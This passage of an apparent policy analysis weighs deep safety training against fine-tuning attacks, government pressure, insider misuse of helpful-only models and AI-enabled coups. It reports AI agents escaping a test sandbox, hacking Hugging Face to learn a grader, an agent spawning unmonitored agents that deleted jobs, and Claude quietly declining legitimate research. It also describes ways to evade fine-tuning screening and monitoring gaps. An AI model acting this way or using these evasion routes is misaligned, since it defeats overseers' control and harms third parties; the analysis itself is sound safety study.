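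Even undisguised attacks can be hard to screen. Providers typically reject a dataset only if it contains too much flagged content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). Suppose a customer submits 5,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful. The same number of harmful examples undid Llama-2's safety training, though the harmless examples here would dilute their effect. Suppose also that the screening wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, so an entirely harmless dataset of this size gets about 50 flags. If the screening recognizes 90% of the harmful examples, the attacker's dataset gets 139 flags and stands out. If careful wording cuts recognition to 30%, it gets 79. A legitimate dataset for training a model to sort crime reports or detect hate speech could easily get more flags than that.

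It is uncertain how well these attacks work on the newest tunable models. GPT-4 is old, and providers have had two years to respond to the covert attack, but Zhang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards through OpenAI's service as recently as 2025. The 99% figure is how often one tuned model complied, not the share of attackers who would succeed. Many attackers would lack the skill to build such a dataset.

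### Damage by honest customers

Vetting customers doesn't prevent them from weakening a model's safety training by accident. The 2023 paper found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also made models less safe, though less so than harmful data did. The effect can be large, as with the Llama-2 model that became much more harmful after learning to summarize conversations. A bank could pass every identity check, submit harmless data and still end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

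Screening the data doesn't help here either, because it contains nothing harmful. That leaves testing the tuned model, which works only for behavior the tests cover. A test for 13 kinds of harmful content should detect that a model has started explaining how to make a weapon, but probably not that it has become more willing to delete files without permission.

Reinforcement fine-tuning adds a second risk, which is that a customer's scoring rule may reward behavior the customer doesn't want. Suppose an airline scores a customer service model by how many complaints it closes. Telling passengers they have no right to a refund closes complaints quickly, so the training could reward the model for saying this even when it is false. Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own login-screen tasks, and most customers who write their own scoring rules will have less experience than Anthropic.

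A customer who weakens a model's safety training by accident isn't hiding anything, so harmful requests and answers reach the provider's filters in plain text, and the customer has good reason to report strange behavior. Also, the weakened model can do harm only if someone asks it for something dangerous or it has the power to act, and both are unlikely for a model that sorts invoices.

### What each gate costs

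The two kinds of damage require different controls on fine-tuning access, and most controls address only one kind. The entries below are partly inferred from how the services work.

| Gate | Main cost | Deliberate attacks | Accidental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Delay, and the loss of customers who can't or won't prove who they are | Makes bans harder to evade; stolen accounts still get through | No effect |
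| Corporate contracts | Small firms and many researchers lose access | Leaves fewer customers to watch, each with more to lose | Little effect, unless the contract requires testing |
| Screening the data | Wrongly rejected datasets, especially in medicine, security and content moderation | Catches open attacks, misses good disguises | Little effect |
| Testing the tuned model | Computing time and delay on every job | Catches models that misbehave openly | The main protection, as far as the tests reach |
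| Filters and monitoring during use | Some blocked legitimate requests, and less privacy | Catches undisguised misuse | Catches some harmful answers, whatever their cause |

Privacy limits some of these controls. Microsoft says its safety evaluations store only the verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model, not the training data. Businesses with confidential records will want that promise, but without the data it could be harder to investigate an attack that nobody detected at the time.

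The easiest improvement is probably a broader test of the tuned model, since the provider can write it once and run it on every fine-tuning job. The test could compare the tuned model with the original on honesty and obedience to restrictions as well as harmful content. It would catch many accidents, but not a model that misbehaves only when it receives a disguised request.

### Can the developer simply withdraw it?

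OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer can give up self-serve fine-tuning. Removing it is the only access control that prevents both deliberate and accidental damage to safety training, and it requires no research. If developers lose little by removing it, the risk from customer fine-tuning is not a reason to prioritize deeper safety training.

Existing customers bear part of the cost. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer asks whether the money spent on tuned models is now wasted. Microsoft may have had such customers in mind when it extended support for tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) says that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of both models. That is a lot of use, but a small number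 of customers for a company of Microsoft's size.

Some customers can manage without tuning. Newer models follow long instructions better, so a customer can often describe a task or include examples in the request. But Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for tuning, and including that many would make each request long and expensive. Customers who need that many could move to an open-weight model. Microsoft's own service offers tuning of gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B, so its customers wouldn't have to change supplier. Withdrawing tuning access would then protect the closed model's safety training, but the customer would be tuning a model whose safety training is no harder to undo.

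Companies can also easily reverse a decision to withdraw fine-tuning. OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason for withdrawing it, and a company that stops offering fine-tuning for commercial reasons can resume for commercial reasons, as Google did. How strong demand for fine-tuning might become is a separate question from whether access controls work.

### What deeper training would add if tuning continues

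It should be easier to make safety training resist removal when customers fine-tune a model through a provider's service than when someone has stolen the weights. Zloczower and colleagues argue that current defenses fail because the attacker can keep training after the defender has finished. A provider can prevent this by limiting the number of updates, the size of each one and the number of times a customer may tune the same model. It can also mix its own safety examples into every customer's data.

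A defense that would only delay someone who stole the weights might therefore be good enough. Booster, for example, held up well on one small model against a 64-step attack with few harmful examples. Real jobs run longer, though. Under one of Microsoft's settings, each step uses 0.2% of the examples, so a single pass through 5,000 examples takes 500 steps. PATCHER did considerably reduce the success of a 2,000-step attack, though on a very small model. A provider could cap jobs at 64 steps, but many customers would then get a model that had barely learned their task.

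Breadth would help most with accidents, because a model whose good behavior survived ordinary retraining would protect customers against failures that nobody thought to test for. It's less clear that either kind of depth would stop a covert attack like the one on GPT-4, because a defense trained on openly harmful examples may not work against disguised ones.

In the earlier calculation, fine-tuning by customers had a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and depth averted 5% of that risk, for a value of 0.10. If developers keep their strongest models closed to tuning and the chance falls to 0.2%, the value drops to 0.01. If they instead open those models to everyone, the chance might rise to 10%, and depth might avert 20% of the risk because the provider limits the training. The value would then be 2.0, enough to justify the whole research program alone. These numbers are invented, like the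 earlier ones, but they show how much the value of depth depends on the developer's business decision about who can fine-tune its models.

Control over fine-tuning access is a reason to postpone research on deep safety training. A developer can't predict when its weights will be stolen, but it decides when to open a stronger model to fine-tuning and could spend a year testing defenses first. It would have to be willing to delay access, and it would need defenses that can be added to a finished model, since retraining from scratch just to offer fine-tuning would rarely be worth the money.

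## Will developers be allowed to keep their models locked?

A developer can delay opening a model to fine-tuning only as long as nobody forces it to. Outsiders can apply pressure through a legal duty, a condition in a government contract or, most weakly, the threat of taking their business elsewhere. Some demands take more control from the developer than others. Dropping a clause from the terms of use doesn't change the model, and a company that supplies a version with fewer refusals can still control the weights. Letting a customer retrain the model gives up some of that control.

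### What the law requires

No US federal or EU law requires developers to offer fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act regulates people who modify general-purpose models, but it doesn't give anyone the right to modify them.

Under the Act, someone who changes a model enough becomes its provider and takes on duties such as documenting the change. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines put the threshold at roughly a third of the computing that went into the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations in a training run is

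$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

A customer who trains a trillion-weight model once on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each therefore uses about 3 × 10^19 operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a third of that threshold is about 100,000 times what the customer uses. A hundred harmful examples were enough to undo Llama-2's safety training, so a customer could remove a model's refusals without becoming its provider.

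The EU asks more of developers on outside evaluation. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice agree to give independent evaluators free access to versions of their riskiest models with the fewest safeguards, including a helpful-only version if they have one. They can skip this for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can provide the access through its own servers, so the evaluators needn't hold the weights. But the Commission can request access to a model when it investigates compliance or systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that doesn't provide it.

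A developer in the EU may not have full control over who sees a version of its model with few safeguards. But it only has to give access to a handful of evaluators and officials, and none of them gains a right to retrain the model for their own use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The strongest pressure against a developer's restrictions came from a customer, the US Department of War (the Pentagon). According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous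 warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon wouldn't accept either limit. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

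The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formalized it in early March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court also rejected the claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. A week later, a Pentagon official said that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

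The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. On September 25, a panel of D.C. Circuit appeals judges voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under that law. The majority held that the government doesn't need to show a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

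On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

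### Did the government try to change the model?

The dispute was mainly about a contract. The designation neither ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude nor let the Pentagon do so. The California court calls the two limits purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them or see how the Pentagon used its model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to compulsion, but the demand was for Claude without the usage restrictions. No one has yet tested whether that law could force a company to retrain a model.

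The appeals court's reasoning does extend to training, though. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". According to Lawfare, the government's underlying worry is that undisclosed guardrails put the company's private morality into the product.

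The evidence that trained refusals caused serious trouble is thin. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The California court also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

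Still, if the appeals ruling stands, a company can become a supply-chain risk partly because of what it trains its model to refuse. CCIA, a trade association, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A developer that wants federal business now has a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the government, even if nobody orders it to.

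Deeper safety training could make this conflict worse, because it makes refusals hard to remove even for a customer with a legitimate need. The developer could get around this fairly easily by making the government's version from a copy of the model saved before that training. That wouldn't restore knowledge the developer had left out of pretraining.

Greenblatt's plan for tolerating jailbreaks assumes that the developer can watch its customers and ban the dangerous ones. In Claude Gov, a monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything, so Anthropic can't catch a misuser no matter how many queries that person sends. The government can monitor its own staff, who are a much smaller and better-vetted group than the public. Apart from that, the model's training is the main technical safeguard left, and it has to work in military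 settings that Anthropic can't observe. This also makes breadth more valuable, even though nobody has stolen or altered the weights.

### What procurement rules ask for

The Pentagon's demand was part of a wider policy. A January 2026 memo from Hegseth called for "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. According to LexBlog, the Pentagon also wants the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and wants them free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers. The objection to tuning directly affects how developers train models. Thirty days is also little time to build and test a separate government version, unless the developer starts before the public release.

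In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a similar contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The law firm thinks the clause was clearly a response to the Anthropic dispute.

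But the draft didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, a reading also given in Subject to Inquiry (2026). A vendor probably couldn't always meet both conditions. It can switch off a filter or rewrite the model's instructions, but a trained refusal is in the weights. The clause would have pushed vendors to remove outer safeguards first, and then perhaps to offer a more permissive version they already had.

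In June, GSA revised the clause to drop the ban on refusals and to limit the government's license to the purposes of each contract and to commercially available features, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The revised clause was still a proposal open for comment when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

A demand for the right to modify models would matter more than either version of the clause. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* says the Pentagon needs military AI systems that it can modify and upgrade, but that its strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights to do so is conflicted. If a contract ever let the Pentagon retrain a frontier model on its own systems, the limits that protect a commercial fine-tuning service would no longer apply. Safety training that resists removal would then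 help as little as it does against a state that has stolen the weights.

### Customers who want fewer refusals

Private customers can stop using a developer's models, though they can't designate the developer a supply-chain risk. Developers have responded mostly by offering permissive versions to vetted users. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work, for approved defenders. Google offers permissive versions of Gemini 4 to similar customers, and Anthropic offers Mythos alongside the more restricted Fable.

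Most customers lose little by using Fable, the restricted version. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. People whose ordinary work resembles an attack lose much more than this average difference.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into its systems. It wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried leading models through their developers' services, and Fortune (2026) reports that it later named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work". The analysis involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says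 that the providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Because of the refusals, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen login details in-house, which the company describes as a second benefit.

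This account comes from the company itself, which hosts open-weight models and so has some interest in the lesson that every security team should keep one ready. But the company also says the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) concludes more broadly that commercial US models have limits as tools for cyber defense.

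Hugging Face needed a capable model that would read malicious code. It didn't need to fine-tune Claude or hold its weights, and a permissive version might have been enough if the company had already been approved to use one. Applying during an attack would probably take too long, so this kind of demand pushes developers to vet more customers in advance. It puts less pressure on them to give access to the weights than a demand for fine-tuning would. But attackers can steal an approved customer's login details, much as outsiders reached Mythos Preview through contractors.

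### Pressure to lock models down

Other laws push developers to guard their models more closely. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The EU's code of practice calls for its signatories to secure the weights of their riskiest models against outside criminals and insiders. Neither stops a developer from selling fine-tuning access, since paying customers have permission to fine-tune the model.

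Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful about what they let customers do. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, a failure of breadth in a closed model that nobody had altered. A company facing such claims over its own model may hesitate to sell customers the means to weaken the model's safety training further, especially while it is unclear who would be liable.

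Within a few months, the US government has pushed for both looser and tighter restrictions on AI models. In February it demanded Claude without Anthropic's limits on use. In June it responded to a jailbreak of Fable 5 with the export controls that took the model off the market. Officials wanted broad use for themselves and tight control over foreigners' access, so the two demands conflict less than they seem to. A developer can try to satisfy both by keeping the public model strict and making permissive versions for approved users, but this gives more people, inside and outside the company, access to a model with few safeguards.

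## What could insiders do with models that have no safeguards?

Developers make permissive versions of their models for their own staff and approved customers, and some of these versions refuse almost nothing. An employee with access to one doesn't need a jailbreak, stolen weights or a fine-tuning service to ask it for help with a crime.

Insiders can also cause harm by accident. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US government definition that covers people who misuse their authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly". The main risk from carelessness is that an insider might leave a dangerous version of a model where someone else can reach it.

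### Why companies keep them

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company makes a helpful-only variant of each production model it tests. Staff use these variants to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide, to write training data for the classifiers that guard the public models, and to play users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests.

One of these tests suggests how much an insider would gain. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. All of them still made critical errors, but Opus 4 is now several generations old.

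Helpful-only training removes nearly all refusals. When Anthropic audited the helpful-only variant of Opus 4.6, the model rarely refused, even when instructed to. The few exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights.

Companies keep several other kinds of internal model. The table combines the inventory in *Closing the AI Security Gap* with examples from Anthropic and OpenAI.

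| Version | What the company uses it for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release model | Testing, and staff's own work before the launch | Claude Mythos Preview, before April 2026 |
| Infrastructure model | Internal work such as AI research and monitoring | Models that produce training data or score answers |
| Helpful-only model | Measuring dangerous abilities | The variant of Opus 4.6 |
| Maliciously fine-tuned model | Finding out how dangerous a model could become after release | Models with extra training on biological data |
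| Model organism | Studying bad behavior and checking that monitors catch it | Models that Anthropic trained to deceive or sabotage |
| Permissive version | Serving vetted customers | GPT-5.5-Cyber, Claude Gov |

Some of these models are also more capable than anything the public can use. Staff at OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and staff at Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). A developer can also keep a model internal indefinitely. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't plan to release a model it calls Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

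### Who can use them, and who would notice

Little is public about who can use helpful-only models. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they log every interaction and roughly how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safeguards, how many can fine-tune internal models, and how many can access the weights. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current practice. They want this information to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of the controls could help a malicious insider, so the public might never see it.

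California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but let them decide most of what to include.

Anthropic has published the most detail. It requires a second employee to approve any request for access to model weights and "other sensitive resources". Those resources may or may not include permission to use a helpful-only model.

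Its monitoring of internal use concentrates on agents, which are models that take actions such as running code. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the sampling rates from the company's August report. For most employees, an automated monitor reads all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. For ordinary traffic without such tools, the extra sampling covers only about 0.02%, and not consistently. If the sampling were random, an employee who asked 100 plain questions would have about a 2% chance that a monitor read even one of them:

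$$1 - 0.9998^{100} \approx 0.02$$

In Greenblatt's plan, an outsider who sent 100 queries had a 99.4% chance of being caught. Anthropic's monitors also look mainly for models that deceive their users or sabotage their work, rather than for users who ask for help with a crime.

An employee would face other obstacles, though. In February Anthropic said that it had separate systems to screen for misuse such as bioweapons development, and ran them "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic. It also logs most of the traffic it doesn't monitor, so investigators could search it later. The 2% figure therefore applies best to crimes that these separate systems don't screen for.

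Anthropic has already found one serious gap in its monitoring. An employee whose use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The new agents ran without monitoring or permission checks, and staff noticed only after one of them deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An employee who did so deliberately would be harder to stop. In the longer term, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behavior by both people and models.

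### One employee, or an infiltrator

Delaney and colleagues assess insider threats by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the insider's skills plus whatever the model adds to them. Motive is the wish to cause harm, which companies try to detect through background checks and records of security violations. Opportunity depends on access, monitoring and other controls. A developer can argue that its internal models are safe by showing that insiders lack at least one of the three. Delaney and colleagues advise against relying on only one, and expect arguments that insiders lack the means to weaken first as models improve.

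An employee who wants help with ordinary fraud gains little from the company's helpful-only model, because anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model and run it at home, where no one is watching. The company's model helps much more with crimes that require abilities only the best models have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. So the danger is greatest when the internal model is far ahead of public ones.

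Very few employees would want to commit such a crime, but the risk grows with the number who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of making a serious attempt (an invented figure). The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 0.5% with 50 people and 39% with 5,000.

An infiltrator already has a motive and takes the job to get the opportunity. Anthropic now thinks that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside vendors that supply people to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that a job in red-teaming, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have been enough. Many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even individuals or small groups with limited resources. The biology classifiers were still off for contractors at the time.

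Neither Delaney and colleagues nor the published accounts of Anthropic's August report describe a case of an insider using a helpful-only model for a serious crime. In the closest incident, contractors obtained an API key and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that insiders don't misuse these models, because few people have looked. Anthropic searched the conversations on its human feedback platforms and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. The Next Web does not mention staff reading the 757, where misuse by Anthropic's employees would have appeared.

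The red-teaming sample was also small, although red-teaming was the job an infiltrator would have wanted. If an infiltrator had produced one of the 378 conversations, the sample had an 8% chance of including it. With ten, the chance of including at least one was about 57%. Even if the sample did include one, the reader would have had to tell a real attempt from an authorized one.

### Leaders who use obedient models to seize power

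Controls on staff access assume that the people who run the company are trustworthy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if they aren't, they could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses top human experts could replace many of these people, so a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without much support.

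They identify three ways this could become possible:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive directs AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, some of which end up in military systems.
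- **Exclusive access.** Executives or officials reserve the best models for themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

These risks can reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to a model that excels at AI research could use it to build secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A coup might not require control of the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

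The scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two routes also require governments or militaries to rely on it heavily. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would try to seize power, though they think the most plausible candidates would start with a more modest goal. They also think the risk is much greater if one developer is well ahead of its rivals. No such coup has happened, so the case for the scenario rests on argument.

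Unlike ordinary insiders, the leaders in this scenario can approve their own access, dismiss people who object and order changes to a model's training. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the security around models without guardrails to be "robust against senior executives". They also recommend independent audits for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful models with several outside organizations. They admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but think some, such as government oversight, would be hard for a leader to remove alone.

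### Would deeper training stop any of them?

The objection to using deep safety training against insiders is that it doesn't help if an employee can already use a helpful-only model, from which the company has deliberately removed the refusals. In that case, it doesn't matter how well the released model's training resists removal or how broadly it generalizes. The direct remedy is to let fewer people use the helpful-only model, log all their requests and have somebody read the suspicious ones. None of this requires new research on training.

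Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data would still limit insiders as well as thieves, because a helpful-only version of the model would lack that knowledge too. But it wouldn't stop an insider from getting help with hacking, or a leader from getting help with a coup. And if the company also kept an unfiltered biology model for approved customers, as Greenblatt proposed, insiders could turn to that model instead. Filtering would help most if far fewer people inside the company used the unfiltered model than the main one.

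Safety training that resists removal could help against an insider who can reach the weights or start training jobs but can't use the official helpful-only model, and so would have to make one secretly. Anthropic describes its reduced-refusal variants as "lightly fine-tuned", which suggests that making one takes little work with the company's tools. At $3 per chip-hour, a $10,000 job takes about three hours on 1,000 chips and might go unnoticed. A $1 million job takes about two weeks on the same chips, and colleagues waiting to use them would probably ask questions.

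That makes resistance more useful against insiders than against a state with stolen weights, because an insider has to hide the work as well as pay for it. The advantage disappears if the insider can copy a version from before the safety training. Delaney and colleagues point out that helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard model during its training. The finished model's resistance wouldn't matter much unless the company also protected every such snapshot and the base model.

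Companies could also delete each version without safeguards after testing it, or run it only on isolated machines. This is a form of access control, but it makes deep safety training more valuable because insiders have fewer alternatives to models with safeguards. Companies can't stop making these versions entirely, because they would lose their best way to measure dangerous abilities.

A compromise would be a model that answers freely only in the field being tested. Such a model may be hard to make with current training methods. Claude Gov refuses less often in national security work, but Anthropic found that in some cases this change also made the model cooperate with misuse the company had not meant to allow. Research on how training generalizes might help developers make narrower exceptions.

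Broad safety training could matter most if a company's leaders tried to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that models used for AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties. If AI did most of the company's research, an executive whose models reliably refused such requests would need human accomplices, who might refuse or report the plan. But a single helpful-only copy that was good enough at AI research could do the work in their place. This protection therefore requires both broad safety training and a rule that no executive can use such a copy alone.

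In the earlier calculation of what depth research is worth, insiders contributed only 0.03 because depth averted 1% of the harm. That 1% still seems reasonable while companies keep helpful-only versions of every model they sell. If a company restricted access to those versions and to the early snapshots, depth might avert 10%, which would raise the value to 0.30. These figures are invented, but most of the improvement depends on the company fixing its access controls first.

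### Could it also stop the developer from fixing mistakes?

Training that resists change might also hinder developers, who often need to correct a model. While training Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, Anthropic included examples meant to teach the model to report its own bad behavior, but a bug made the training reward the bad behavior as well. When a response started with harmful text, the model went along with it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar stage, according to the August report, which Zvi quotes. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the error.

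Anthropic caught this fault early. If a company found such a fault only after making its model resistant to change, it might have to overcome that resistance to fix it. The same resistance that preserves a model's refusal to make weapons could equally preserve a secret loyalty.

Small repairs could also require much more computing. Anthropic's risk report allows for "patch" runs that use less than 5% of the computing used to fine-tune a model. If a defense made every change take 100 times as much computing, a patch that now takes 1% would take as much as the entire original fine-tuning.

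Defenses are designed to block harmful changes to a model and allow useful ones, but the two can look alike in the weights. A developer that loosens refusals so that security teams can analyze malicious code makes much the same change as an attacker who wants help writing it, and no current defense can distinguish the developer's training from the attacker's.

There is little evidence that resistance to retraining has already obstructed a developer. The closest example is a safety experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but didn't invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they read its notes. Anthropic found this troubling. Zvi thought a well-behaved model might reasonably decline the request, provided it did so openly. Either way, the difficulty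 arose because Claude's refusal extended to legitimate research, which is a drawback of broad refusals, and not because its weights resisted retraining.

A developer can avoid most of the difficulty of correcting a hardened model by saving a copy from just before the hardening, correcting that copy, and hardening it again. Repeating the hardening might make each update take much longer, since PATCHER lengthened safety training by half or more. The developer would also have to guard the saved copy as closely as its helpful-only models, because an unhardened copy is what an insider would want.

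## Does shallow safety training matter when there is no attacker?

Theft, customer fine-tuning and misuse by insiders all begin with a person who wants something the developer forbids. A model can also misbehave while doing work the developer gave it, and restricting who can copy or change the weights doesn't prevent that. The clearest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a routine test.

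### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model of similar size that only a few of its staff used. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran many copies of each model at once. Each copy, or agent, was meant to work alone in a closed environment with no internet access. To see everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

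According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents escaped this environment, reached the internet and took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service |
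| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about agents' activity; staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the service, and staff find that agents had gained control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
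| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes the incident public |

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, who had written Redwood Research's plan for tolerating jailbreaks. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was a helpful-only model.

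The agents' instructions were clear that only the intended flaw counted. Many noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but took part anyway because it might help the group.

The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so they could have got full marks by calculating the flags and handing them in.

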